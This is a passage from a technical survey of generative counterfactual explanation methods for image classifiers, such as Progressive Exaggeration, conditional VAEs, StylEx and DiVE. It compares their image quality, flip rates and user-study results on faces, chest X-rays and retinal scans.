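Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured an FID of 13.2 for the method, compared with 35.8 in the original smiling experiment. The image sets and set-ups differed, so FIDs from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods.

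Progressive Exaggeration also has a limit that better image quality would not remove. It produces a single image for each photograph and bin, so it can miss other ways to change the prediction. In one test, a classifier accepted artificial scenes if the object was red or the floor was cyan, and Progressive Exaggeration found only one of the two. DISSECT adds a second input that selects among several ways to change the prediction.

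The 2021 study shows the value of the classifier's signal most clearly. Singla and colleagues compared their conditional GAN with CycleGAN, which learned to translate between normal and abnormal chest X-rays without using the classifier. CycleGAN's images were more realistic, with FIDs of 30 to 77 against 102 to 166 for the conditional GAN. But only 43% to 57% of CycleGAN's images, depending on the condition, received the opposite label, compared with 91% to 98% for the conditional GAN. A discriminator can therefore accept an image as abnormal even when the image does not cross the target classifier's boundary.

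xGEM matched the conditional GAN's success rates of 91% and 97% for two of the three conditions and reached 66% for the third. A search can therefore be just as good at changing the label. The more consistent advantage of the conditional GAN in this study was that its images looked more realistic than xGEM's.

The generator can still lose small details of the photograph. The 2021 version compares each anatomical region separately during reconstruction and uses an object detector to check whether items such as pacemakers remain. When the detector found a pacemaker in the original image, it also found one in the generated image 52% of the time with this loss, compared with 40% with the plain pixel loss. The detector is 80% accurate, so some of the misses may be its own mistakes, but many pacemakers probably did disappear.

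### Whether people can see the change

Singla and colleagues had online workers judge images from the 2019 version, taking the majority of eight votes for each question. In the first task, workers saw two generated images of the same person and chose the one who looked younger or was smiling more. When the images came from opposite ends of the range, the majority was right in 94% of the age comparisons and 89.5% of the smile comparisons. For other pairs, which could be much closer together, the figures were 73% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

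In the second task, workers saw a series and chose whether age, smile, hairstyle or beard was changing, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. They chose correctly for 99% of the smile series, 87% of the beard series and 72% of the age series, but for only 50% of the series made for a classifier of bangs, where the changes were subtle.

The changes are therefore usually visible and recognizable, unlike adversarial noise. However, people could give the same answers about images from an ordinary face editor, so these tasks do not test whether the classifier uses the changes people saw. A third task and a related experiment used a classifier with a planted gender bias. On chest X-rays, the average heart size in the generated images increased with the requested probability of cardiomegaly, an abnormally enlarged heart.

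### The cost of a new generator

A trained conditional generator is fast. Zhao (2020), in *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations*, trained one that takes the desired class instead of a probability and returns only the change to add to the photograph. It produced 201 images of characters per second on one GPU, compared with 63 for the pixel search CEM. CEM was about 4,300 times slower in Khorram and Li's test, so speed comparisons evidently depend heavily on how each group runs the baseline.

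Zhao's figure also leaves out training. The plain StyleGAN search in Zaher and colleagues' test took 1.6 minutes per image. At that rate, a generator that takes two days to train (an invented figure) saves computing time only after about 1,800 images. Training one would be worthwhile for an audit of 10,000 portraits, but not for a handful of disputed decisions.

The GAN also has to be retrained from scratch whenever the classifier changes. A team comparing ten versions of a smile classifier would need ten conditional generators, whereas xGEM could use the same VAE for all ten. In the 2021 study, Singla and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each of three labels of a single classifier.

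One generator can cover several classes, as Zhao's does. In *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021) also trained one generator for all four combinations of young or old and smiling or not smiling. The generator receives both the current and the desired prediction. Its CelebA images had an FID of 5.76, compared with 96.56 for an earlier conditional generator that tended to add a similar smile to every face. This design avoids training a generator for each label, but it still requires one for each classifier.

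Separate generators also make classifiers harder to compare. If two classifiers share a frozen generator and the same search settings, differences between their counterfactuals come from the classifiers, but if each has its own generator, some differences may come from the generators' training. The erratic results in the weight experiments suggest this could matter. Training each generator more than once would show how much the images vary for the same classifier, but it would multiply the computation required.

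The generator can also learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. A frozen generator's range does not depend on f, so a search can use only the misleading changes already within that range. Conditional training uses the gradient of f to update the generator's weights, so if a faint texture raises the smile probability, the generator can learn to produce that texture.

Zhao raises this concern about adversarial examples and reports that they did not appear in the experiments, probably because the discriminator makes it hard to fool the classifier with unnatural images. The evidence is mostly visual and comes from digits, letters and Chinese characters. Zhao found that the method performed worse on photographs of bird species, which differ in finer details. The discriminator may also miss a pattern too faint to look unnatural. Some of C3LT's digits lost their new label when blurred, even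 though C3LT uses a similar discriminator. Blurring the images would be an easy way to check a conditional generator for the same problem.

Progressive Exaggeration is best suited to someone who has many images to explain, a classifier that will stay the same for a while, and access to the classifier's gradients. After training, it produces a graded series for any new photograph almost immediately. Users without those conditions have less demanding options. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) uses pretrained generators without retraining or conditioning them, and the generator's training data need not match the classifier's. Two other methods need only the classifier's outputs. Sobieski and Biecek's method finds a direction from one image. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*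 (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) starts from Stable Diffusion, a pretrained text-to-image model, and learns new text embeddings that represent the images and the classifier's classes.

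## Conditional variational autoencoders

A VAE can take a condition as an extra input, much as the GAN in Progressive Exaggeration does. In a conditional VAE, both the encoder and the decoder receive a condition y, such as "smiling" or "not smiling". Training minimizes the two terms of the plain VAE with y added:

‖x − G(z, y)‖² / (2c²) + β · KL( q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z) )

Apart from y and the weight β, the symbols mean the same as in the plain VAE. Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018) state the objective with β = 1 in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) keep β adjustable in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*.

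### Swapping the condition

Turning a smiling portrait into an unsmiling one takes three steps.

1. Encode the photograph together with its present label, "smiling", to get the code z.
2. Keep z and change the label to "not smiling".
3. Decode z with the new label.

Ideally, z holds the person's identity, the pose and the lighting, and y alone decides whether the face smiles.

The decoded picture would normally be blurry. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, restore the lost detail with a correction. Their decoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel value. Suppose a pixel value in the photograph is 0.70 and the decoder gives it a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the actual value is two standard deviations above the mean. If the new label lowers the mean to 0.40 and leaves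 the standard deviation unchanged, the counterfactual's value is also set two standard deviations above the mean, at 0.50. If the label doesn't change, this method returns the original photograph exactly. The correction could also carry over traces of the old class that the decoder failed to reproduce, such as the fine edges of teeth.

### When the swap changes nothing

Swapping the label works only if the code does not already contain the class. During training, the code and the label always come from the same photograph, so they never conflict. If the code contains the smile, the decoder can draw it from the code alone and reach the same reconstruction error as it would by using the label. Swapping the label then pairs the code of a smiling face with the label "not smiling". This combination never occurred in training, and the reconstruction error does not determine which of the two controls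 the output.

The KL term favours the intended solution, because repeating the label in the code increases the term. But a binary label carries at most ln 2, or 0.69, nats of information, while the KL term totals about 730 nats in one CelebA model described below. Monteiro and colleagues note that a larger β or a smaller code pushes the model towards using the condition, though neither guarantees a code free of class information.

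In *Adversarial Information Factorization*, Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017) trained a conditional VAE with an added discriminator on CelebA and tried to remove the smile from smiling faces by swapping the label. An independent classifier judged only 22% of the results to be unsmiling. The researchers had set the KL weight to 0.005 to get good reconstructions, but this low weight also weakened the pressure to keep the label out of the latent code.

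To check whether a decoder ignores the label, one has to swap the label on real images and see whether the attribute changes. Generating random faces with each label is not a reliable test, because De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that a model can respond to the condition when it generates from random codes, yet ignore it when the code comes from a real image. Reconstructing an image with its original label is an even weaker test, since a decoder that ignores the label entirely can pass it perfectly.

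Changing the condition can have less effect in sharper VAEs. In *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders for Visual Counterfactuals*, Vercheval and Pižurica (2021) built VAEX, a hierarchical VAE conditioned on the target classifier's probabilities. Its code is split into layers that run from coarse features to fine detail. With a classifier that distinguishes men from women, swapping only the condition changed the prediction for just 13.9% of CelebA images. They attribute this to the fine layers, which hold so much of the original picture that they override changes in the coarse ones.

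Each layer combines a prediction from the coarser layers with a correction computed from the photograph. Vercheval and Pižurica shrink the corrections in the finer layers by multiplying them by a factor r. The success rate rose to 71.4% at r = 0.8, 96.1% at r = 0.6 and 100% at r = 0. Their printed formula contradicts their description by applying r to the prediction instead, so an implementation should follow the description. At r = 0 the model generates all the fine detail anew, and the FID was worse, at 66.0 compared with 48.1 for plain reconstructions.

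### Keeping the class out of the code

Creswell and colleagues remedy this by penalizing class information in the code, z. They train another network to predict the label from z, and at the same time train the encoder to make that network fail. With this change, the success rate for removing smiles rose from 22% to 98%, and the reconstruction error did not increase.

Klys and colleagues found no such benefit from the penalty. On 64-by-64 CelebA images, their conditional VAE changed the glasses label successfully in 96.0% of cases without the penalty and 95.2% with it. The problem therefore depends on the model and its settings, so the plain swap is worth testing first.

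They did better by also giving the class its own part of the code. For each attribute, their model reserves two numbers, w, whose prior is a tight Gaussian around (0, 0) for one label and a wider one around (3, 3) for the other. A penalty keeps label information out of the rest of the code. The success rate rose to 99.6% for glasses, and from 88.9% to 97.8% for facial hair. Varying w also produces different kinds of glasses or beards, which a single yes-or-no label cannot do. *Disentangling Latent Space for VAE by Label Relevant/Irrelevant Dimensions* (Zheng and Sun, 2018) divides the code similarly, with one Gaussian per class in the part that depends on the label.

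De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead fine-tune the model with randomly changed attributes. They decode the image with the new value and adjust the VAE until a separate predictor recognises that value. A constraint keeps the original VAE loss from getting worse. After they changed the recorded sex on brain scans, the predictor's AUC for the new value (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from about 0.82 to 0.99. However, the same kind of predictor guided the fine-tuning and produced the scores, so part of the improvement may be changes that only those predictors detect. The fine-tuning is also not always necessary. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) reports that models ignoring the condition is a problem on some datasets, and *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) reports sufficient image quality without fine-tuning.

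### What the condition stands for

Even when the swap succeeds, the meaning of the counterfactual depends on what y represents. If y is the true label, the counterfactual shows what this person might look like smiling. The conditional VAE generates the image without using the target classifier f, so f may still label it "not smiling".

If y is a concept that a person has named, such as glasses, the swap produces a picture of the same face with glasses. The classifier f is used only after this step, on both pictures, to measure how much glasses affect its prediction.

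If y is the prediction of f, the counterfactual shows what the portrait might look like if it resembled the pictures that f labels "smiling". Only this choice ties the generator to a particular classifier during training, since a different f would give different values of y. VAEX and the GAN of Van Looveren and colleagues both work this way, and neither needs true labels.

VAEX is rather loosely tied to the classifier f, because it learns from stored probabilities and never receives the gradient of f. Vercheval and Pižurica noticed that faces smiled more as they became more female, and attributed this to a bias in the classifier. But if women smile more often in the CelebA photographs, the VAE would add smiles even for a classifier that does not use smiles.

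An accurate classifier's predictions also differ little from the true labels. Vercheval and Pižurica's classifier disagreed with the labels on only 1.5% of images. Its probabilities contain more information about f than its predicted labels do, but they were bunched near 0 and 1. Vercheval and Pižurica spread them out with a formula that turns 0.99 into 0.87 and 0.999 into 0.93.

### Measuring the effect of a concept

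Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, use a conditional VAE to measure how much a named concept C affects a classifier. They define the effect as

E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]

where I is an image and "do" means setting the concept while leaving everything else alone. Simply comparing images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't would give a different answer. If most photographs of bicycles also contain cars, a bicycle classifier will score images with cars higher, even if removing the cars would leave its predictions unchanged.

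Their VAE takes both the concept and the class label as conditions. They estimate the effect in two ways:

- The decoder-only estimate draws a random code, decodes it with and without the concept, and averages the difference in f over many codes.
- The encoder-decoder estimate encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept flipped, and compares f on the original and the new image.

Goyal and colleagues tested both on datasets where they could remake each image with the concept changed, so they knew the true effect of the change. One contains horizontal and vertical bars coloured red or green, with direction as the class and colour as the concept. For another, COCO-Miniplaces, they pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They varied how often the concept appeared in each class to make the classifiers depend on it more or less.

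| Share of each class with the concept | Known effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Rooms, 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |

The decoder-only estimate came within about 0.06 of the known effect in every setting. The encoder-decoder estimate was often only half the known effect, and in one case a tenth of it. A likely reason is that the code of a real image already contains the concept, so flipping the condition changes too little. This is a problem for explaining single predictions, because only the encoder-decoder version can start from a particular photograph. On coloured handwritten digits, both estimates were within 0.005 of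 the known effect.

The true effect is unknown for CelebA, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates of how blonde hair affects a classifier of men and women with those from edits by StarGAN, an image-translation GAN. In the most biased setting, the estimated effect was 0.523 with StarGAN, 0.513 with the encoder-decoder method and 0.585 with the decoder-only method. This agreement is weaker evidence than the tests above, because both generators learn from photographs and could both change makeup along with hair.

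The VAE can confuse concepts that usually occur together, so Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class label should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. On the coloured digits, the class label had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check would be a clear warning, but passing both does not prove the estimate right. Monteiro and colleagues suggest resampling the training data to make the attributes independent, which requires some examples of every combination of attributes.

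### A classifier inside the latent space

The remedies above try to keep the class out of the code. The GdVAE of Haselhoff and colleagues deliberately puts it there, in a known position. Each class has its own Gaussian prior over codes, with a learned mean that serves as the class's prototype. Classifying a code means asking which of these Gaussians makes it more probable, so the classifier has no weights of its own. With two classes that share a covariance matrix Σ, Bayes' theorem gives a linear logit:

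s(z) = wᵀz + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two means. The decision boundary in the latent space is flat, so no search is needed to cross it. To reach a chosen logit δ by moving in a direction u, one computes

z′ = z + u · (δ − s(z)) / (wᵀu)

Setting u = w gives the shortest path in ordinary latent distance. Setting u = Σw gives the shortest path when Σ sets the scale of each coordinate. This second direction is μ₁ − μ₀, which is parallel to the line between the prototypes.

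As an invented example, take w = (2, 4), b = 0 and Σ with 1 and 0.25 on its diagonal. A code at (−1, −0.5) has a logit of −4, or a probability of 1.8%. Moving the code along w until its logit is 0 takes it to (−0.6, 0.3), while moving it along Σw takes it to (0, 0).

The formula is exact only for the code. The user sees a decoded image, which the encoder may map back to a code other than z′. Haselhoff and colleagues add a loss that penalises this difference but does not remove it. On CelebA, the typical gap between requested and actual probability was about 0.19 for the Σw version, compared with 0.11 for Progressive Exaggeration adapted to the same classifier. GdVAE's images stayed closer to the originals and had a better FID, 85.6 against 191.7.

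The prototypes can also be decoded and inspected. Those of the smile classifier looked female, which Haselhoff and colleagues interpreted as a possible sign of bias. The classifier was 91.1% accurate for women and 89.9% for men. This difference is small, given that the figure for men varied by 1.4 points between training runs.

This transparency comes from training the classifier and the VAE together. GdVAE's decision rule consists of its own Gaussians, so, like Clarity, it explains its own classifier and cannot audit an existing f. Someone who deploys GdVAE gets explanations of the model that makes the decisions, but loses some accuracy on harder data. On CIFAR-10, GdVAE reached 65.1% accuracy, against 69.0% for a comparable model with a separate classifier.

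### Several Gaussians for each class

*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) returns to explaining an existing classifier f. Its VAE assigns several Gaussian clusters to each class and trains on the labels that f predicts. To explain an input, the method, LAPACE, draws a straight line from the input's latent code to the centre of each cluster of the target class, decodes points along the line and runs f on them. The first point with the new label is the closest counterfactual on that path, and the cluster centre is the most typical one. LAPACE needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works for random forests, which have no gradient.

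All the measured results are for tabular data on credit, wine, income and criminal reoffending. Handwritten digits appear only in an illustration that turns a 5 into three styles of 7, so the method's value for photographs is untested. On the tabular data, f assigned every decoded cluster centre to the intended class. Jiang and colleagues warn that this depends on successful training and that users must check it for each new model.

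The cluster centres also kept their class under all 20 retrained versions of each classifier. This stability is useful to a loan applicant, because an updated model may assess their new application. It is less useful to an auditor examining one particular model, who cannot learn what is peculiar to that model from an example that every retrained version classifies the same way.

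## Separating the attributes that change a prediction

A search that follows one path usually changes everything the classifier responds to, all at once. Suppose an age classifier's logit for "old" depends on three numbers in the code, with weights of 3 for grey hair, 2 for wrinkles and 1 for glasses, and a portrait starts at a logit of −7. A gradient search raises the three numbers in the proportion 3 to 2 to 1, and reaches the decision boundary when they have risen by 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The picture then shows grey hair, wrinkles and a faint pair of glasses. A viewer might notice the glasses first, although they account for only 0.5 of the 7 logits. GANalyze's shared direction has the same drawback for a whole set of images.

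Each number in this example controls a single attribute, but in an entangled latent space, the number that adds glasses may also add wrinkles. Changing only that number would still not show which of the two affects the prediction. Separating the attributes therefore requires a latent space in which each number controls one attribute, and a search that changes only a few numbers at a time. StylEx, DiVE and DISSECT, all from 2021, do this in different ways.

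### Style coordinates in StyleGAN2

In StyleGAN2, a mapping network turns the random code z into an intermediate code w of 512 numbers. Each layer of the generator then computes style coordinates from w, one for each of the layer's channels (grids of values that later layers combine into the image). Each style coordinate sets how strongly its channel varies across the picture. Changing one number in w affects every layer, while changing one style coordinate directly affects a single channel.

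Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, compared the three sets of numbers in a face generator that has 9,088 style coordinates. They ran 40 attribute classifiers on 500,000 generated faces, then tested how well each set of numbers predicts 31 of the attributes. Their disentanglement score is 1 if every coordinate captures at most one attribute, and their completeness score is 1 if every attribute depends on a single coordinate.

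| | Random code z | Intermediate code w | Style coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Completeness | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Some coordinates are very specific. Separate ones control whether an ear is visible, its shape and whether there is an earring. The scores cover only faces and attributes that already have labels, so they are weak evidence about other subjects, such as leaves or retinal scans.

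### How StylEx involves the classifier

Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, built StylEx on these coordinates. An ordinary StyleGAN2 has no particular reason to represent a detail that matters only to one classifier, so they train a new StyleGAN2 together with an encoder, and use the fixed target classifier f in two places:

1. Encode a photograph x to get w = E(x), and run the classifier to get f(x).
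2. Append f(x) to w, and compute the style coordinates from both.
3. Generate the reconstruction x′.
4. Adjust the encoder and generator to reduce the adversarial loss, the reconstruction loss and the KL divergence between f(x′) and f(x).

The reconstruction loss compares the two images by their pixels, their LPIPS features and their codes. The KL term catches details that these comparisons might miss. Suppose a small lesion in a retinal scan raises the classifier's probability of disease from 0.1 to 0.9. A reconstruction that omits the lesion gets a KL penalty of 1.76, even if the lesion covers so few pixels that the pixel loss hardly changes.

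Progressive Exaggeration also uses a KL term, but it trains its generator to change the classifier's output. StylEx is trained only to reproduce photographs while preserving the classifier's output, and its counterfactuals come from moving the style coordinates after training.

### The AttFind search

AttFind, the second part of StylEx, looks for single style coordinates that raise the logit of a chosen class y:

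1. Collect images that the classifier does not assign to y, and compute their style coordinates.
2. For each image, raise one coordinate by a fixed amount, generate the result and record how much the logit of y changes. Repeat with the coordinate lowered, and do the same for every other coordinate.
3. Average the changes over all the images. Discard any coordinate for which both raising and lowering it increase the logit on average.
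4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
5. Remove the images whose logit this change raised by more than a threshold, since the coordinate already explains them.
6. Return to step 3 with the remaining images, and stop when none are left or the list has reached the desired length.

Step 5 keeps the list from filling up with attributes that work on the same images. If adding glasses is enough for half the portraits, the next round considers only the other half and may find grey hair. (The printed pseudocode joins the two stopping conditions so that the loop ends only when both hold. An implementation should follow the description in the text, where either is enough.)

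Step 2 takes the most computation. For 250 portraits and, say, 5,000 coordinates, it requires generating 2.5 million images, although one can store the results and reuse them in every round. AttFind uses only the classifier's outputs, while training StylEx also requires the classifier's gradient.

Wu and colleagues use a simpler method to find the coordinates for an attribute. They average each coordinate over example images that have the attribute, and choose the coordinates that differ most consistently from the average over all images. As few as 10 to 30 examples can be enough. But when explaining a smile classifier, this method could select a lipstick coordinate because smiling people in the examples wear lipstick more often, whereas AttFind would select it only if changing it affects the classifier's logit.

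To explain the prediction for a single image, one can list the coordinates with the largest individual effects on it, which may differ from those with the largest average effects. The supplementary page of *Explaining in Style* presents them as a row of knobs, each changing one attribute of a portrait. If no single change flips the prediction, a greedy search adds changes one at a time, choosing the one that helps most given those already made, until the prediction flips. For one plant leaf, three changes with small individual effects flipped the prediction when combined.

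### What ordinary generators leave out

Lang and colleagues took 1,000 randomly chosen images and counted how often changing at most ten coordinates flipped the prediction. They compared StylEx with two alternatives, AttFind applied to an ordinary StyleGAN2 and coordinates selected by Wu and colleagues' method.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, StyleGAN2 trained with the classifier |
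|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

On faces, almost all the benefit comes from AttFind. Including the classifier in the generator's training adds less than one percentage point, because a generator trained without it still has to learn hair, skin and glasses to make realistic portraits.

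When the classifier was not involved in training the GAN on retinal scans, it classified every generated scan as healthy. The generator could not produce signs of the disease, so no choice of latent coordinates could have changed the prediction. A discriminator can accept a scan as realistic whether or not it contains a small lesion, so ordinary GAN training does little to make the generator reproduce one.

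A complete failure like this is easy to notice. The leaf results are more worrying for anyone using an off-the-shelf generator, because the ordinary StyleGAN2 still flipped 58.2% of predictions and a user could easily mistake the attributes it found for a complete list.

The experiment removes the classifier's output from the generator's input and drops the KL loss at the same time, so it does not show which matters more. A 100% flip rate also does not prove that the changes are meaningful, since a generator trained with the classifier's gradient can learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. That is less likely here because the top attributes for both retinas and leaves matched known signs of disease.

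Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes flipped only a quarter of the predictions. Flipping 94% took 40 changes, and by then the explanation has much the same problem as a single path. A replication, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, found that image quality, as measured by FID, also gets worse as more attributes are changed.

### Whether people can tell the attributes apart

In Lang and colleagues' user study, participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same attribute. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy with StylEx's top six attributes, compared with Wu and colleagues' selection, was 98.3% versus 85% for perceived age, 96% versus 78.3% for perceived gender, 93.3% versus 65% for cats and dogs, and 91.6% versus 91% for leaves.

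Another group of participants described each change in one to four words. Their descriptions all shared a word, such as "glasses", for all but one of StylEx's attributes, but for fewer than half of the attributes from Wu and colleagues' selection.

The user study tests whether people recognise the changes, and the flip rates measure whether the changes affect the classifier. Together they still don't establish that the classifier responds to the change people recognise. A coordinate that everyone describes as "glasses" might also make the skin look slightly older, and the classifier could be responding to the skin. Wu and colleagues propose a measure that would help detect this, attribute dependency, which records how much other attributes change when one is edited.

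A separate replication by van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style* supports some of these results. Using the original team's released trained weights, they found the same top attributes for the age classifier. In their own user study, people matched the animations correctly 97.8% of the time for age and 94% for gender. The 30 participants agreed less when describing the changes in words. For one attribute, 93% used "mustache", but only 37% used the most common word for a change in skin brightness.

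They could not compare training with and without the classifier, the most important comparison, because the original training code was unavailable and the original model had taken about a week to train on eight GPUs. They trained a small version on handwritten 8s and 9s, but training was unstable. The classifier used for the example they show always predicted 8, so that model had in effect learned without a classifier. The other replication trained models on three datasets at reduced resolution and reports that its results support the original claims.

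### Trivial counterfactuals

Even a counterfactual that changes only one attribute may not be very informative. If a smile classifier misses someone's slight smile, a search may widen the smile. This shows that the classifier responds to smiles, as it was trained to do, but not why it made the mistake. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call such counterfactuals trivial. They prefer images in which the smile stays the same and the prediction changes because of another attribute, such as hair, since this would expose an association that the classifier should not have learned.

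Trivial counterfactuals are still somewhat useful to an auditor. If widening a smile did not change a smile classifier's prediction, that would be a serious warning. But once the auditor knows that the classifier responds to smiles, more pictures of wider smiles add little.

DiVE, the method that Rodríguez and colleagues propose, searches for several different counterfactuals at once. It uses a VAE with a 128-number code, trained without the target classifier, so the same VAE can serve many classifiers. The VAE is a β-TCVAE, a variant that puts extra weight on one part of the KL term, the total correlation:

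KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · q(z₂) · … · q(z₁₂₈) )

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The total correlation is zero when the numbers in a code are statistically independent. Researchers hope these independent numbers will correspond to separate attributes.

For a photograph with code z, DiVE optimizes n perturbations ε₁ to εₙ together and decodes each one as G(z + εᵢ). It minimizes

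sum over i of [ counterfactual loss + λ · proximity loss ] + α · diversity loss

The counterfactual loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the desired output. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.) The proximity loss is ‖x − G(z + εᵢ)‖₁ + γ · ‖εᵢ‖₁, where the second term favours perturbations that leave most code numbers unchanged. The diversity loss grows with the squared cosine similarity between each pair of perturbations and is zero when they are all perpendicular. Because of the square, the loss treats opposite perturbations the same as identical ones. Kocasari and colleagues penalise the cosine itself, which can reward a direction for reversing another.

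Perpendicular perturbations can all be trivial. For example, if changing one number in the latent code raises the corners of the mouth and changing another exposes the teeth, the two changes are perpendicular, but both add a smile.

### Steering away from the obvious attribute

To avoid this, DiVE estimates how strongly each code number influences the classifier and restricts which ones a perturbation may change. It uses the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇z log p(y|z) multiplied by its own transpose, where y follows the classifier's own predicted probabilities. For a classifier with two classes, this simplifies to

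F = average of p(1 − p) · ∇z s ∇z sᵀ

where s is the logit and p the probability of the decoded image. The diagonal entry for a code number is large if changing that number strongly affects the logit. Because of the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the decision boundary and about 0.007 at a logit of 5, the matrix mainly reflects images about which the classifier is uncertain.

A version called DiVE-Fisher sorts the code numbers by their diagonal entries and divides them into groups, one for each perturbation. The paper's main text restricts each perturbation to its own group, but the formula in the supplement contradicts this by freezing that group and letting the perturbation change all the others. Either way, at least one perturbation cannot change the most influential code numbers.

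A second version, DiVE-FisherSpectral, also uses the rest of the matrix. The entry for two code numbers is large in magnitude when both strongly affect the logit for the same images. Spectral clustering, which groups items by pairwise similarity, puts such numbers together, and each perturbation may change only one cluster. Ideally, everything that contributes to a smile is in one cluster, so perturbations that change other clusters must flip the prediction some other way.

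Both versions assume that the most influential code numbers represent the intended attribute. This could be wrong for the classifiers that most need an explanation. If a smile classifier relied mainly on perceived gender, masking the most influential numbers would block the change that reveals the fault. The clustered version handles this better because the gender cluster would still get its own perturbation.

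### How often DiVE finds something non-trivial

Rodríguez and colleagues used an oracle classifier, trained on a different, larger set of faces, to check the results automatically. A counterfactual counts as non-trivial if it changes the target classifier's prediction but the oracle still predicts the original attribute. The table shows their results for a classifier of young and old faces. To make the comparison fairer, they ran xGEM with DiVE's architecture and then also with a β-TCVAE.

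| | Non-trivial | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.1% | 3.74 |
| xGEM, DiVE's architecture | 18.6% | 6.92 |
| xGEM, DiVE's architecture and β-TCVAE | 34.6% | 6.70 |
| DiVE | 43.5% | 4.81 |
| DiVE-Fisher | 43.0% | 4.82 |
| DiVE-FisherSpectral | 51.1% | 4.58 |

The β-TCVAE alone raises xGEM's rate by 16 percentage points, and DiVE's extra losses add another nine. Sorting code numbers by influence does not raise the rate further here, but clustering them adds about eight points. In a broader test on 320 CelebA images, both Fisher versions had higher average success rates than plain DiVE.

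Progressive Exaggeration changes the fewest attributes and has by far the lowest non-trivial rate. This makes sense because its training pushes images towards typical members of the target class. The straightforward way to do that for an age classifier is to make the person look older or younger.

However, the automatic check has a serious weakness in that it would count an adversarial example as a success, since such an example also changes the target classifier's prediction but not the oracle's. A high success rate could therefore mean that a method finds meaningful associations, or only that it finds changes too slight or strange to change the oracle's prediction.

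Rodríguez and colleagues also asked 20 people whether the attribute was present in counterfactuals made from 160 CelebA images. Judged by their answers, the gap between the methods almost disappears: 38.4% of xGEM's counterfactuals were non-trivial, compared with 38.7% for plain DiVE and 41.9% for DiVE-FisherSpectral. The correlation between the human answers and the oracle's ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of images, half of which were ambiguous to the oracle. The test also covered many attributes besides age. But the oracle is meant to approximate human judgement, so DiVE's advantage in finding non-trivial counterfactuals is probably much smaller than it appears in the first table.

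The evidence for DiVE's image quality is stronger. For the smile classifier, DiVE had an FID of 29.4 and a face-verification accuracy of 97.3%, compared with 35.8 and 85.3% for Progressive Exaggeration, and 66.9 and 91.2% for xGEM with DiVE's architecture. xGEM's 91.2% also confirms that its 0% in Singla and colleagues' comparison was mostly due to a poor VAE.

### DISSECT and the guessing network

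DISSECT, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, extends Progressive Exaggeration so that one generator can reach the desired output in K different ways. The generator receives a concept number k along with the bin for the desired probability. With K = 2, a user could request a 0.8 probability of smiling through concept 1 and then through concept 2, and compare the two pictures.

Progressive Exaggeration's losses would not make the two pictures differ, so DISSECT adds a third network, the disentangler. It predicts which concept number the generator used from the original and changed images. It does the same with the changed image and the version the generator turned back towards the original. Training penalizes both the disentangler and the generator for wrong predictions. If two concepts always produced the same change, the disentangler could do no better than chance, which gives a loss of ln 2,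 or 0.69, for each pair of images. The generator can reduce this loss only by making the two concepts look different. No one has to label the concepts or say what they should be.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on three datasets:

- 3D Shapes contains the artificial scenes mentioned earlier, which the classifier accepts if the object is red or the floor is cyan.
- SynthDerm contains drawings of skin lesions that they made for this purpose. A lesion counts as melanoma if it is asymmetrical, jagged, multicoloured or large, and melanomas also have surgical markings more often.
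- CelebA supplied the photographs for a smile classifier with a deliberately planted bias.

To isolate the disentangler's contribution, they also trained a version of Progressive Exaggeration that receives the concept number but has no disentangler. They then trained a separate network to recognise which concept had changed each image.

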